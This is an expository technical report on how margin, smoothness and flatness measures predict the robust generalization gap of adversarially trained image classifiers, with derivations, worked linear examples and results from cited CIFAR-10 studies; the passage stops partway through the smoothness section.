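# Margin, smoothness and flatness as generalization measures for adversarially robust neural networks

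## What gap are these measures meant to predict?

Researchers compute generalization measures from a trained image classifier to predict how well its resistance to adversarial attack will carry over to images outside its training set. A common problem is that a classifier can withstand nearly every attack on its training images but still misclassify more than half of new images under attack. Researchers have concentrated on three families of measures. Margin is how far an example lies from being misclassified, smoothness is how little the classifier's output changes when the input changes, and flatness is how little the loss changes when the network's weights change. All three are meant to predict a difference between two error rates, and what that difference means depends on the attack.

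### The classifier and the attack

A classifier with weights $w$ takes an image $x$ and returns a score, called a logit, $z_i$ for each of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest one. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The loss is zero when the network gives the true class probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

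Most experiments on these measures use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels in colour. An unmodified image is a benign example. An attacker can create an adversarial example by adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, within a budget $\varepsilon$, to raise the classifier's loss. The budget usually limits the largest change to any single value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, and on CIFAR-10 it is typically $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Each of an image's 3,072 values can then change by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range, and all of them can change at once. Researchers call this set of permitted changes the threat model.

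Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker tries to find the permitted change that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer tries to find weights that keep the loss low even under that change (the outer minimum). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the image or at a random point near it. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that has left the budget. PGD10 takes ten steps.

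Three training methods recur throughout this literature.

- AT, plain adversarial training, replaces each training image with its PGD version and minimizes the loss on that.
- TRADES minimizes the loss on the benign image plus a penalty on the largest change in predicted probabilities that an attack within the budget can cause.
- MART combines a loss on attacked images with a similar penalty, which weighs more heavily the less probability the network gives to the true class of the benign image.

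PGD finds a harmful perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a classifier's accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around single images and found the final losses so similar that they conjectured no other gradient-based attack would do much better. That conjecture needs qualifying because PGD can fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss vanishes, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though it doesn't change any of the classifier's predictions.

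Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if none of them causes a misclassification. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The remaining two are FAB, which is also gradient-based, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, and in all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

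### Robust error, robust loss and the gap

Robust error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong under attack, including those it gets wrong without one. Robust loss is the average cross-entropy on adversarial examples. Robust loss can change while robust error stays the same, because the loss depends on how much probability the network gives the true class. Suppose two networks misclassify the same attacked image, and one gives the true class a probability of 40% while the other gives it 1%. Each network has made one error, but their losses on that image are about 0.9 and 4.6.

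The difference between robust loss and robust error matters in practice. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) saw the robust test loss of an AT network climb to around 4 late in training. A classifier that gave all ten classes equal probability would score $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. When the loss is this high, a training trick can lower it substantially by making wrong answers less confident, with little effect on how many there are. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly hedged labels, lowered the robust loss in this way but reduced robust test error only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Robust loss and robust error also call for different attacks, because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as the classifier errs and so does not maximize the loss. Stutz and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack for robust error and 20-step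 PGD for robust loss.

With robust error written as $E$, the robust generalization gap of a network with weights $w$ is

$$g(w) = E_{\text{test}}(w) - E_{\text{train}}(w).$$

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) defines the gap as robust error on the whole distribution of possible images, estimated with a test set, minus robust error on the training set. The definition remains in use. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts robust test accuracy from robust training accuracy under PGD10, which gives the same number. Some papers instead report a gap in robust loss, and for the reasons above, a measure may track one gap but not the other.

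Kim and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks in different ways and found robust generalization gaps from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks withstood the PGD10 attack on every training image, but none of those exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test set.

The gap between robust test error and robust training error is less sensitive to the choice of attack than either error alone, at least where a weaker attack misses about as many errors on both sets. Stutz and colleagues' AT network had a robust error of 8.4% on training images and 61.0% on test images under PGD, against 10.7% and 62.8% under AutoAttack. Both errors were about two points higher under AutoAttack, but the gap only changed from 52.6 to 52.1 points.

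### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, running longer rarely hurts, because a deep network can fit its training set perfectly and still improve, or at least hold steady, on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. Their CIFAR-10 network reached its lowest robust test error, 43.2%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. After that, robustness kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images, and robust test error was 51.4% by the end of training. They named this phase robust overfitting.

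Robust overfitting appeared on every dataset tested. Robust test error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was half as large. Training with TRADES also led to overfitting, and gentler learning-rate schedules smoothed the error curve without preventing the rise. Wider networks were more robust overall, but their robust test error also rose when training went on too long.

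The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest robust error on images held out from training. Using 1,000 held-out images and a smaller network, Rice and colleagues reached 46.9% robust test error, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen using the test set. Weight penalties and standard data augmentation on their own did no better than early stopping. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled data gave a clear improvement, lowering the error to 40.2%.

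They also found that plain AT, stopped at the right moment, reached 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% that the TRADES paper had reported for the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had come from the choice of checkpoint. This also affects comparisons of measures across published models, because some of those models are early-stopped and others are not.

Robust overfitting is related to the gap, but it is a change in one network's test error between two moments in training, whereas the gap is the difference between training and test error at a single moment. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments, AT's test error ended 8.2 points above its early-stopped value of 54.6%. Had it stayed at 54.6% while the training error fell to its final 10.7%, the gap would still have been 43.9 points, so most of the gap comes from how thoroughly the network fits the attacked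 training images.

The problem is still open six years later. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls robust generalization a persistent challenge and cites theoretical reasons for it, including proofs that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness to random and adversarial perturbations, lists overfitting as a significant weakness of adversarial training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the most robust checkpoint of a training run with the last one and finds that some test images lose their robustness between the two, although the network still classifies them correctly when they are not attacked. These images can withstand only smaller changes than before, which is one reason to look at margins.

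### Equal test error, unequal gaps

A small gap does not make a classifier robust. The definition can be turned round to read

$$E_{\text{test}}(w) = E_{\text{train}}(w) + g(w),$$

and a network can keep the second term small by doing badly on the first. Two models from Stutz and colleagues' experiments make the point. One uses TRADES. The other uses AT with self-supervision, an extra task in which the network must also recognise by how many quarter turns an image has been rotated. Plain AT is there for comparison, and all figures are percentages under AutoAttack.

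| Training method | Robust error, training | Robust error, test | Gap (points) | Robust error, test, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 10.7 | 62.8 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| TRADES | 15.8 | 56.7 | 40.9 | 53.4 |
| AT with self-supervision | 45.0 | 57.1 | 12.1 | 56.8 |

TRADES and self-supervised AT have nearly the same robust test error, at 56.7% and 57.1%. Stutz and colleagues evaluated on 1,000 images, so the difference is only four images, well within the sampling error of about 1.6 points on each figure. But the two models' generalization gaps are 40.9 and 12.1 points. A measure that perfectly predicts the gap must therefore place the models far apart, so it cannot also perfectly predict their robust test error.

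Early stopping improves TRADES by 3.3 points but self-supervised AT by only 0.3 (last column), so the two methods tie only at the end of training. A claim that a measure "goes with better robustness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the target and the checkpoint.

### What a measure is for

A generalization measure is a number computed from a trained network, normally with the training data alone, that should rank networks by their gap. Using only training data makes the measure a prediction, since anyone with enough fresh labelled images could attack those images and measure the gap directly. Stutz and colleagues, however, computed flatness mainly on test examples and checked the training-set version separately.

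*Flatness After All?* (2025) gives an example from ordinary, non-adversarial training. For networks with different architectures and settings, the paper computes several measures of how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights, then compares each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by gap. It scores agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order in opposite ways. The best measure reached τ = 0.84, which means agreement on 92% of pairs if there are no ties.

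Ranking is only one thing that people ask of a measure, and a success at one task is poor evidence for the others.

A measure can appear in a proved upper bound on robust error. With high probability over the choice of training set, robust error on new data is then no higher than some quantity computed from the training set plus a term that depends on the measure. *S2O* (2026) proves such a bound by PAC-Bayesian analysis, which treats the weights as random and adds a penalty for how far training has moved their distribution from one fixed in advance. In this bound, the term depends on how strongly the network's weights correlate with one another. A bound can be correct and still be useless for ranking networks. For example, upper bounds of 300% and 400% on the robust error of two networks don't show which is better, because error can never exceed 100%.

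An empirical predictor needs no theorem, only a correlation with its target across trained networks, but that correlation may be due to another factor, such as the training method. Training methods differ in their gaps, so a measure that only identified the method would correlate with the gap but would be useless for choosing between two networks trained with the same method. The choice of target also matters. Kim and colleagues tested their measures against both robust test accuracy and the gap, and some measures tracked one much better than the other.

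The remaining use is as a training objective, where the trainer adds the property to the loss. TRADES does this with its penalty on output change, and *S2O* turns its bound into a training method. But training for a property changes the training error as well as the gap. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, a classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly smooth and has a gap of exactly zero, but it is wrong 90% of the time. A penalty can also improve robustness on new images even if the property it targets ranks trained networks poorly.

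### Distance from error, changes to the input, changes to the weights

Margin measures record how close an example is to being misclassified, either as a distance in the space of images or as a lead in predicted probability over the nearest rival class. Smoothness measures record how far the output moves when the input varies within the attack budget, whether or not the predicted class changes. Flatness measures record how much the robust loss rises when the weights vary and the attack budget stays fixed. Kim and colleagues use finer categories, with separate groups for weight size and gradient size. This report groups the input gradient with smoothness because it is a local rate of change with respect to the input.

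Smoothness as a generalization measure describes the classifier as a function of its input, with the weights held fixed. Papers on the same subject also use the word as optimization theory does, where a loss is β-smooth if its gradient with respect to the weights never changes by more than β times the change in the weights. Theorists assume this to prove how gradient descent behaves. *PRBench* uses this second meaning when it describes a theory of robust overfitting in which the adversarial loss is β-smooth only up to an additive error η, and generalization worsens in proportion to η.

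## How is margin measured under attack, and why should a wide margin help?

Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, note that the literature uses the word margin for one class's lead over the others in the network's outputs, and for distance to the decision boundary, measured either in the space of images or in a hidden layer. This distinction matters under attack because a network can have a large output lead on an image that lies very close to the decision boundary.

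### Leads in the output

The logit margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class:

$$m(x,y) = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i.$$

The logit margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Logits have no fixed unit, so a logit margin of 5 can be large for one network and small for another. The probability margin uses the probabilities $p_i$ instead of logits, which confines it to the range from −1 to 1. For both measures, a higher value means a wider margin.

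Kim and colleagues average the probability margin over the training set. They also take the 10th percentile of the probability margins, $\gamma_{10}$, and report $1/\gamma_{10}^2$, so a higher value of this second measure means a narrower margin. When an attack succeeds on more than 10% of the training images, however, $\gamma_{10}$ is negative, and squaring removes the sign. Percentiles of 0.2 and −0.2 both give 25. If the percentile drops from −0.2 to −0.5, the measure falls from 25 to 4, as though the margin had widened.

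Average cross-entropy belongs with the margins because it falls as they grow. The loss on one example can be written as

$$-\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_i)}\Big).$$

The largest term in the sum is $e^{-m}$ and there are $K-1$ terms, so the loss lies between $\log(1+e^{-m})$ and $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$. With ten classes, a logit margin of 5 puts the loss between 0.007 and 0.059. A low average loss therefore means wide margins on most examples. But having wide margins on most examples doesn't guarantee a low average loss, because the loss has no upper limit and a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

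Each of these measures can be computed on benign examples, giving the lead before the attack, and on PGD examples, giving the lead that remains afterwards. Kim and colleagues report both values. They also cite earlier work in which AT and TRADES networks were about equally robust but had very different margin distributions on both benign and PGD examples. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the margin on PGD examples can be wider than the true worst-case margin.

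### A linear classifier under attack

For a linear classifier, the worst case has an exact formula. Take two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w \cdot x$. Its margin is $y\,w \cdot x$. An attacker who can change each input value by up to $\varepsilon$ wants to make this as small as possible:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;+ \min_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} \sum_j y\,w_j\delta_j.$$

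The attacker can choose each $\delta_j$ separately. The best choice is always a full step of size $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $y\,w_j$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$. Adding up these losses gives

$$y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose $w = (2, -1)$, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, $y = +1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The benign margin is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and $\|w\|_1 = 3$, so the attack lowers the margin to $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. The attacked input is $(0.4, 0.3)$, which the classifier still labels correctly. The attacker would need a budget of $0.8/3 \approx 0.27$ to reach the boundary.

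That last number is the input margin, the distance from an example to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Its value depends on how distance is measured. The boundary is 0.27 away if distance means the largest change to any one value, but $0.8/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.36$ away in a straight line. When distance is measured the same way as the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$, a correctly classified example withstands every permitted attack if its input margin exceeds $\varepsilon$ and fails if its margin is smaller, which directly links input margin to robust error.

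Nobody can compute the input margin of a deep network exactly at reasonable cost. Mouton and colleagues estimate it by treating the network as linear around the example. For the true class $i$ and a rival $j$,

$$d(x) \approx \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_i(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the lead in logits, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. For the linear classifier above, the estimate is exactly 0.36.

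### Rademacher complexity

It isn't obvious why wide margins on training images should tell us anything about new images. Learning theory answers by measuring how easily a set of classifiers could have fitted the training data by chance. Rademacher complexity is one such measure. Toss a coin for each of the $n$ training examples and record $\sigma_i = +1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. Then find the function in the class $\mathcal{H}$ whose values agree best with the tosses, and average that agreement over all possible tosses:

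$$\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

The complexity is 0 for a class with a single function and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training examples. Random coin tosses contain nothing to learn, so a class that matches them well when they are used as labels could also match the real training labels without learning anything that applies to new examples.

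A standard theorem turns this into a guarantee. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the choice of training set, every function in the class satisfies

$$\text{loss on new data} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2\,\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathfrak{R}$ is the complexity of the class of losses. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and $\alpha = 0.01$, the last term is only about 0.02, so the complexity is what counts. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply the theorem to classifiers under attack by replacing each example's loss with the highest loss within the budget. The inequality keeps its form, but the complexity changes.

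### The robust margin bound

Yin and colleagues account for margin with a ramp loss, which is 1 if an example's worst-case margin is zero or negative, 0 if it is at least $\gamma$, and a straight line in between. The average ramp loss is at least the robust error and at most the share of examples with a worst-case margin of at most $\gamma$. Along the line, the loss falls at a rate of $1/\gamma$, so a change in margin changes the loss by at most $1/\gamma$ times as much. The complexity of the losses is therefore at most the complexity of the margins divided by $\gamma$.

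For linear classifiers with $K$ classes, this leads to the following bound. Fix $\gamma$ in advance, and let $W$ be the largest size allowed for each class's weight vector. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$E_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\#\{i : \text{worst-case margin of } x_i \le \gamma\}}{n}}_{\text{training examples with a narrow margin}} + \;\frac{C}{\gamma}\; + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

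where $E_{\text{new}}$ is robust error on new data and $C$ depends on the training inputs, $W$, $K$, $\varepsilon$ and the number of input values. The worst-case margin against a rival class $k$ is the lead over $k$ minus $\varepsilon\|w_k - w_y\|_1$, which is the two-class result with the difference between two weight vectors in place of $w$.

In theory, wide margins help because they allow a large $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ makes the complexity term smaller but counts more training examples as narrow, which raises the first term. If nearly all training images keep a wide margin under attack, a large $\gamma$ adds little to the first term, and the guarantee on new data is strong. If the classifier only just gets its attacked training images right, any $\gamma$ big enough to shrink the complexity term will count most of them as narrow.

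However, the bound limits robust test error, not the robust generalization gap, so a classifier with wider training margins can have a better guarantee on test error but a larger gap.

### Where the number of pixels enters

By the linear formula, an attacker who can change every pixel can lower the margin more on larger images, even if the weight vector's Euclidean length stays fixed. Suppose that an image has $d$ input values and each weight equals $1/\sqrt{d}$. The weight vector has a Euclidean length of 1 whatever $d$ is, but its ℓ1 norm is $\sqrt{d}$, so the attack can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this is about 1.7. If the ℓ1 norm were 1 instead, the attack could lower the margin by only about 0.03, whatever the size of the image.

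The same quantity raises the Rademacher complexity. In the worst-case margin $y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the second part is identical for every example. Its agreement with the coin tosses therefore depends only on their average, which is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. If the weights satisfy $\|w\|_r \le W$, where $\|w\|_r = (\sum_j |w_j|^r)^{1/r}$, the largest possible ℓ1 norm is $W d^{\,1-1/r}$. Yin and colleagues prove that, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

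$$\max\Big\{\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}),\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{\,1-1/r}}{\sqrt{n}}\Big\} \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}_{\text{adv}}) \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}) + \frac{\varepsilon W d^{\,1-1/r}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of linear classifiers without an attack and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{adv}}$ is the class of their worst-case margins. The complexity never falls under attack. With a limit on Euclidean length ($r = 2$), the extra term grows with $\sqrt{d}$. With a limit on the ℓ1 norm ($r = 1$), the exponent is zero and the dimension drops out of the term. An ℓ1 limit of $W$ is a stricter condition than a Euclidean limit of $W$, so the better bound covers fewer classifiers.

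The attack adds a term that depends on dimension, but for linear classifiers on images at the usual budget, this term is too small to account for gaps like the 52 points that Stutz and colleagues measured for AT. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the complexity under a Euclidean limit is already between $0.35\,W\sqrt{d/n}$ and $0.5\,W\sqrt{d/n}$ without any attack, because the length of the image grows with $\sqrt{d}$. An attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ adds at most $0.03\,W\sqrt{d/n}$, which is less than a tenth of the complexity without an attack.

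For deep networks, Yin and colleagues have a lower bound on complexity. If the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch its input) is at most $\rho$, the complexity under attack is at least

$$c\,\rho\,\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the training set. They contrast this with an earlier upper bound for networks without an attack, where the dimension appears explicitly only inside a logarithm. The two terms in the brackets have the same proportions as in the linear case, so the attack's share of this lower bound is again small for images. But a lower bound doesn't limit how complex an attacked deep network can be, so the attack may add much more than this.

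A margin bound for a network also requires the worst-case margin, which is hard to compute even with one hidden layer. Yin and colleagues avoid computing it by using a semidefinite relaxation, an easier optimization problem whose solution is a guaranteed limit on how far the attack can lower the margin. Their bound counts the training examples whose margin, after subtracting this limit, is at most $\gamma$. If the sum of the absolute values of the first layer's weights is bounded, the bound depends only logarithmically on the input dimension. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer, while most experiments on robust generalization use deeper ones.

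### A different verdict on linear models

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) concludes that an attack doesn't make linear models any more complex. The disagreement comes from a different definition of complexity. For one set of weights, let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in loss at any training example when that example moves by at most $t$. Chu's concave complexity is the height at $t$ of the lowest concave curve that never dips below $\Delta$, maximized over the weights in the class.

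For a linear score and an attack that can change each input coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, the concave complexity is $t$ times the largest ℓ1 norm in the class, with or without the attack. For a given classifier, the attack subtracts the same amount, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, from the margin of every example. The differences between margins stay the same, so the margin is no more sensitive to changes in the input than before. This is consistent with the increase in Rademacher complexity, which compares classifiers with different weights, because the amount subtracted varies between classifiers. Chu also derives the upper bound of Yin and colleagues from a more general inequality.

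Chu argues that the concave version is closer to reality, since the attack only shifts the losses. To use it for generalization, however, $t$ must be at least the Wasserstein distance between the training sample and the true distribution, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. In high dimensions, this distance shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/d}$. The dimension is now in the exponent instead of being a multiplying factor, which weakens the guarantee far more. For CIFAR-10, the rate gives a factor of $50{,}000^{-1/3072} \approx 0.996$, and halving it would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images, whereas halving $1/\sqrt{n}$ takes only four times as many.

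Experimental results on dimension also conflict. Yin and colleagues report that the adversarial generalization gap grows with dimension on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They designed a test of this using linear classifiers trained on 1,000 images. Chu adapted the design to convolutional networks, also trained on 1,000 images, and found a larger accuracy gap with 196-pixel images than with 3,136-pixel images. Making the networks wider or deeper did not greatly increase the gap. The 196-pixel digits also have less detail, so Chu's experiment changed more than the dimension. I would not take either result as evidence of how image size affects deep networks in general.

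### Why confidence alone gains nothing

The robust margin bound depends on margin only relative to the size of the weights. Multiplying every weight of a linear classifier by 10 makes each worst-case margin ten times as wide, but it also makes the limit $W$ ten times as large, and $C$ grows in proportion to $W$. If $\gamma$ is also replaced with $10\gamma$, the same training examples count as narrow and $C/\gamma$ is unchanged. The guarantee and all the predictions therefore stay the same, although the classifier has become much more confident.

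Dividing the worst-case margin by the ℓ1 norm removes the effect of scale:

$$\frac{y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_1} = \frac{y\,w\cdot x}{\|w\|_1} - \varepsilon.$$

The right-hand side is the input margin minus the attack budget. In the example, it is $0.27 - 0.1 \approx 0.17$ before and after the multiplication. So under an ℓ1 limit, a strong guarantee requires the training examples to have input margins well above the attack budget. For deep networks, the corresponding step is to divide the logit margin by a Lipschitz constant, which belongs with the smoothness measures.

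Most margin measures in use have no such correction. The table applies them to the benign example above, treating that example as the whole dataset and converting $w\cdot x$ into probabilities with the two-class softmax.

| Measure | A wider margin means | $w = (2,-1)$ | $w = (20,-10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | higher | 0.8 | 8 |
| Probability margin | higher | 0.38 | 0.999 |
| Inverse squared 10th-percentile margin | lower | 6.9 | 1.0 |
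| Average cross-entropy | lower | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| Input margin (largest change) | higher | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Boundary thickness | higher | 0.36 | 0.09 |

By the first four measures, the margin has widened, although the boundary hasn't moved and an attacker needs the same budget as before. This matters in practice because once a network classifies all its attacked training images correctly, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy just by scaling up its logits. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a low average cross-entropy to go with a small gap, and among the networks of Kim and colleagues, low cross-entropy went with a large gap.

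### Boundary thickness

In the last row of the table, the margin gets narrower as confidence grows. Yaoqing Yang and colleagues introduced boundary thickness in 2020 as an extension of margin. It measures how gradually the network's answer changes on the way from an image $x$ to an adversarial example $x^*$ that gets a different label. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the probability of the class predicted at $x$ minus the probability of the class predicted at $x^*$, evaluated at the point $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x^*$ between them. Boundary thickness is

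$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - x^*\|_2 \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{a < D(\lambda) < b\}\,d\lambda\Big],$$

which is the average length of the part of the segment where $D$ lies between $a$ and $b$. Kim and colleagues follow Yang's settings of $a = 0$ and $b = 0.75$. To find $x^*$, they use ten PGD steps with a limit of 1 on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, instead of the usual limit on the largest change.

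In the linear example, $D$ reaches 0.75 at a logit margin of $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. With the original weights, the example's margin is only 0.8, so the whole path to the boundary counts towards the thickness, which equals the Euclidean distance of 0.36. With weights ten times as large, the margin starts at 8, and only the last 0.09 of the path counts, where the margin falls from 1.95 to 0. With $a = 0$, the boundary is therefore thick only if it is some distance from the example and the network's confidence falls gradually along the path.

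According to Kim and colleagues, Yang and colleagues argue that a thin boundary causes both poor robustness and a large robust generalization gap, so networks with thicker boundaries should have smaller gaps. The linear theory gives this argument some support, since thickness at least doesn't increase when a network merely becomes more confident. But Yang and colleagues compared only networks trained with AT, which doesn't show whether thickness can rank networks trained by different methods. Thickness is also averaged only over pairs with different labels, so it leaves out every image on which the attack fails. As a result, the average covers nearly all images for a fragile network but only the most vulnerable ones for a highly robust network.

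### Input margins as predictors

Input margin has the strongest theoretical justification of these measures, because it does not depend on the network's confidence and it determines whether an attack can succeed. Mouton and colleagues tested how well it predicts generalization in standard training, without attacks. They used 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization, divided into eight tasks. All the networks had a training loss near zero, so ranking them by test accuracy was nearly the same as ranking them by generalization gap. For each network, they averaged the estimated input margin over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They then compared the ranking by average margin with the ranking by test accuracy.

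Plain input margins predicted accuracy poorly. Kendall's τ averaged 0.24 across the tasks and ranged from −0.14 to 0.68, where positive values mean that wider margins went with higher accuracy. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks it was 0.03. Mouton and colleagues argue that this happens because the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction that has little to do with the data. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. Altering those pixels may change a network's answer, but real test images never contain such changes.

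Restricting the search for the boundary to the directions in which the training images vary most, found by principal component analysis, raised the average τ to 0.66. Between three and eight directions were enough, depending on the dataset. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, τ rose from 0.03 to 0.80. For margins in the first hidden layer, the average τ was 0.51. On one of the eight tasks, however, the restriction lowered τ from 0.36 to 0.23. Comparisons between networks of different depths were also less reliable, because shallow and deep networks showed separate relationships between margin and accuracy.

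This success doesn't carry over directly to adversarial robustness. Test images from the same source as the training images rarely vary much in directions where the training images don't, but an attacker can change an image in any direction. In one of the tasks, Mouton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary dropped rapidly after the first few sets of components, and they suggest that nearby boundaries in the middle-ranked directions partly explain why networks are vulnerable. A classifier can have a wide margin in the five main directions and still fail under a tiny change in another. The plain input margin determines whether an example is still classified correctly under attack, even though it was the weaker predictor in standard training.

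## How is smoothness measured, and why should a smoother classifier help?

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the logit margin and on how fast that margin can shrink as the image changes. Smoothness measures describe the rate of change. For each of the four measures below, a lower value means a smoother classifier.

### Four measures of smoothness

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities. With $p$ for the benign image and $q$ for the attacked one, it is

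$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the attack leaves every probability unchanged. Kim and colleagues use PGD10 to look for the perturbation that makes it largest, then average the result over the training set. TRADES penalizes the same quantity during training. One drawback is that it covers every class, including those the classifier would never predict. According to *THAT* (2021), a paper on adversarial training at scale, classes with near-zero probability account for a dominant share of the TRADES objective.

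The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the logits per unit of change in the image:

$$\max_{0 < \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|z(x+\delta) - z(x)\|_1}{\|\delta\|_\infty}.$$

Kim and colleagues again search with PGD10 and average over the training set. PGD may miss the steepest direction, so the measured value can be lower than the true one. Neither this measure nor the KL divergence uses the true label, so both can also be computed on new, unlabelled images.

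The input-gradient norm is the size of $\nabla_x L$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image. Kim and colleagues use its Euclidean length. But an attacker who moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, so the ℓ1 norm suits the usual threat model better. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ1 norm is between 1 and 55 times the Euclidean length, so the two norms can rank networks differently.

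Input curvature is how fast the gradient itself changes as the image changes. It comes from the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, and a common summary is the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Gradient and curvature together give an approximation to the loss under a small perturbation:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

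For the linear classifier from the discussion of margins, with $w = (2,-1)$, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack raises the loss by 0.103, from 0.371 to 0.474. The gradient term accounts for 0.093 of this rise and the curvature term for 0.010. The table gives all four measures for this example, before and after multiplying the weights by 10.

| Measure | $w = (2,-1)$ | $w = (20,-10)$ |
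|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 3 | 30 |
| Input-gradient norm (Euclidean) | 0.69 | 0.0075 |
| Input curvature (largest eigenvalue) | 1.07 | 0.17 |

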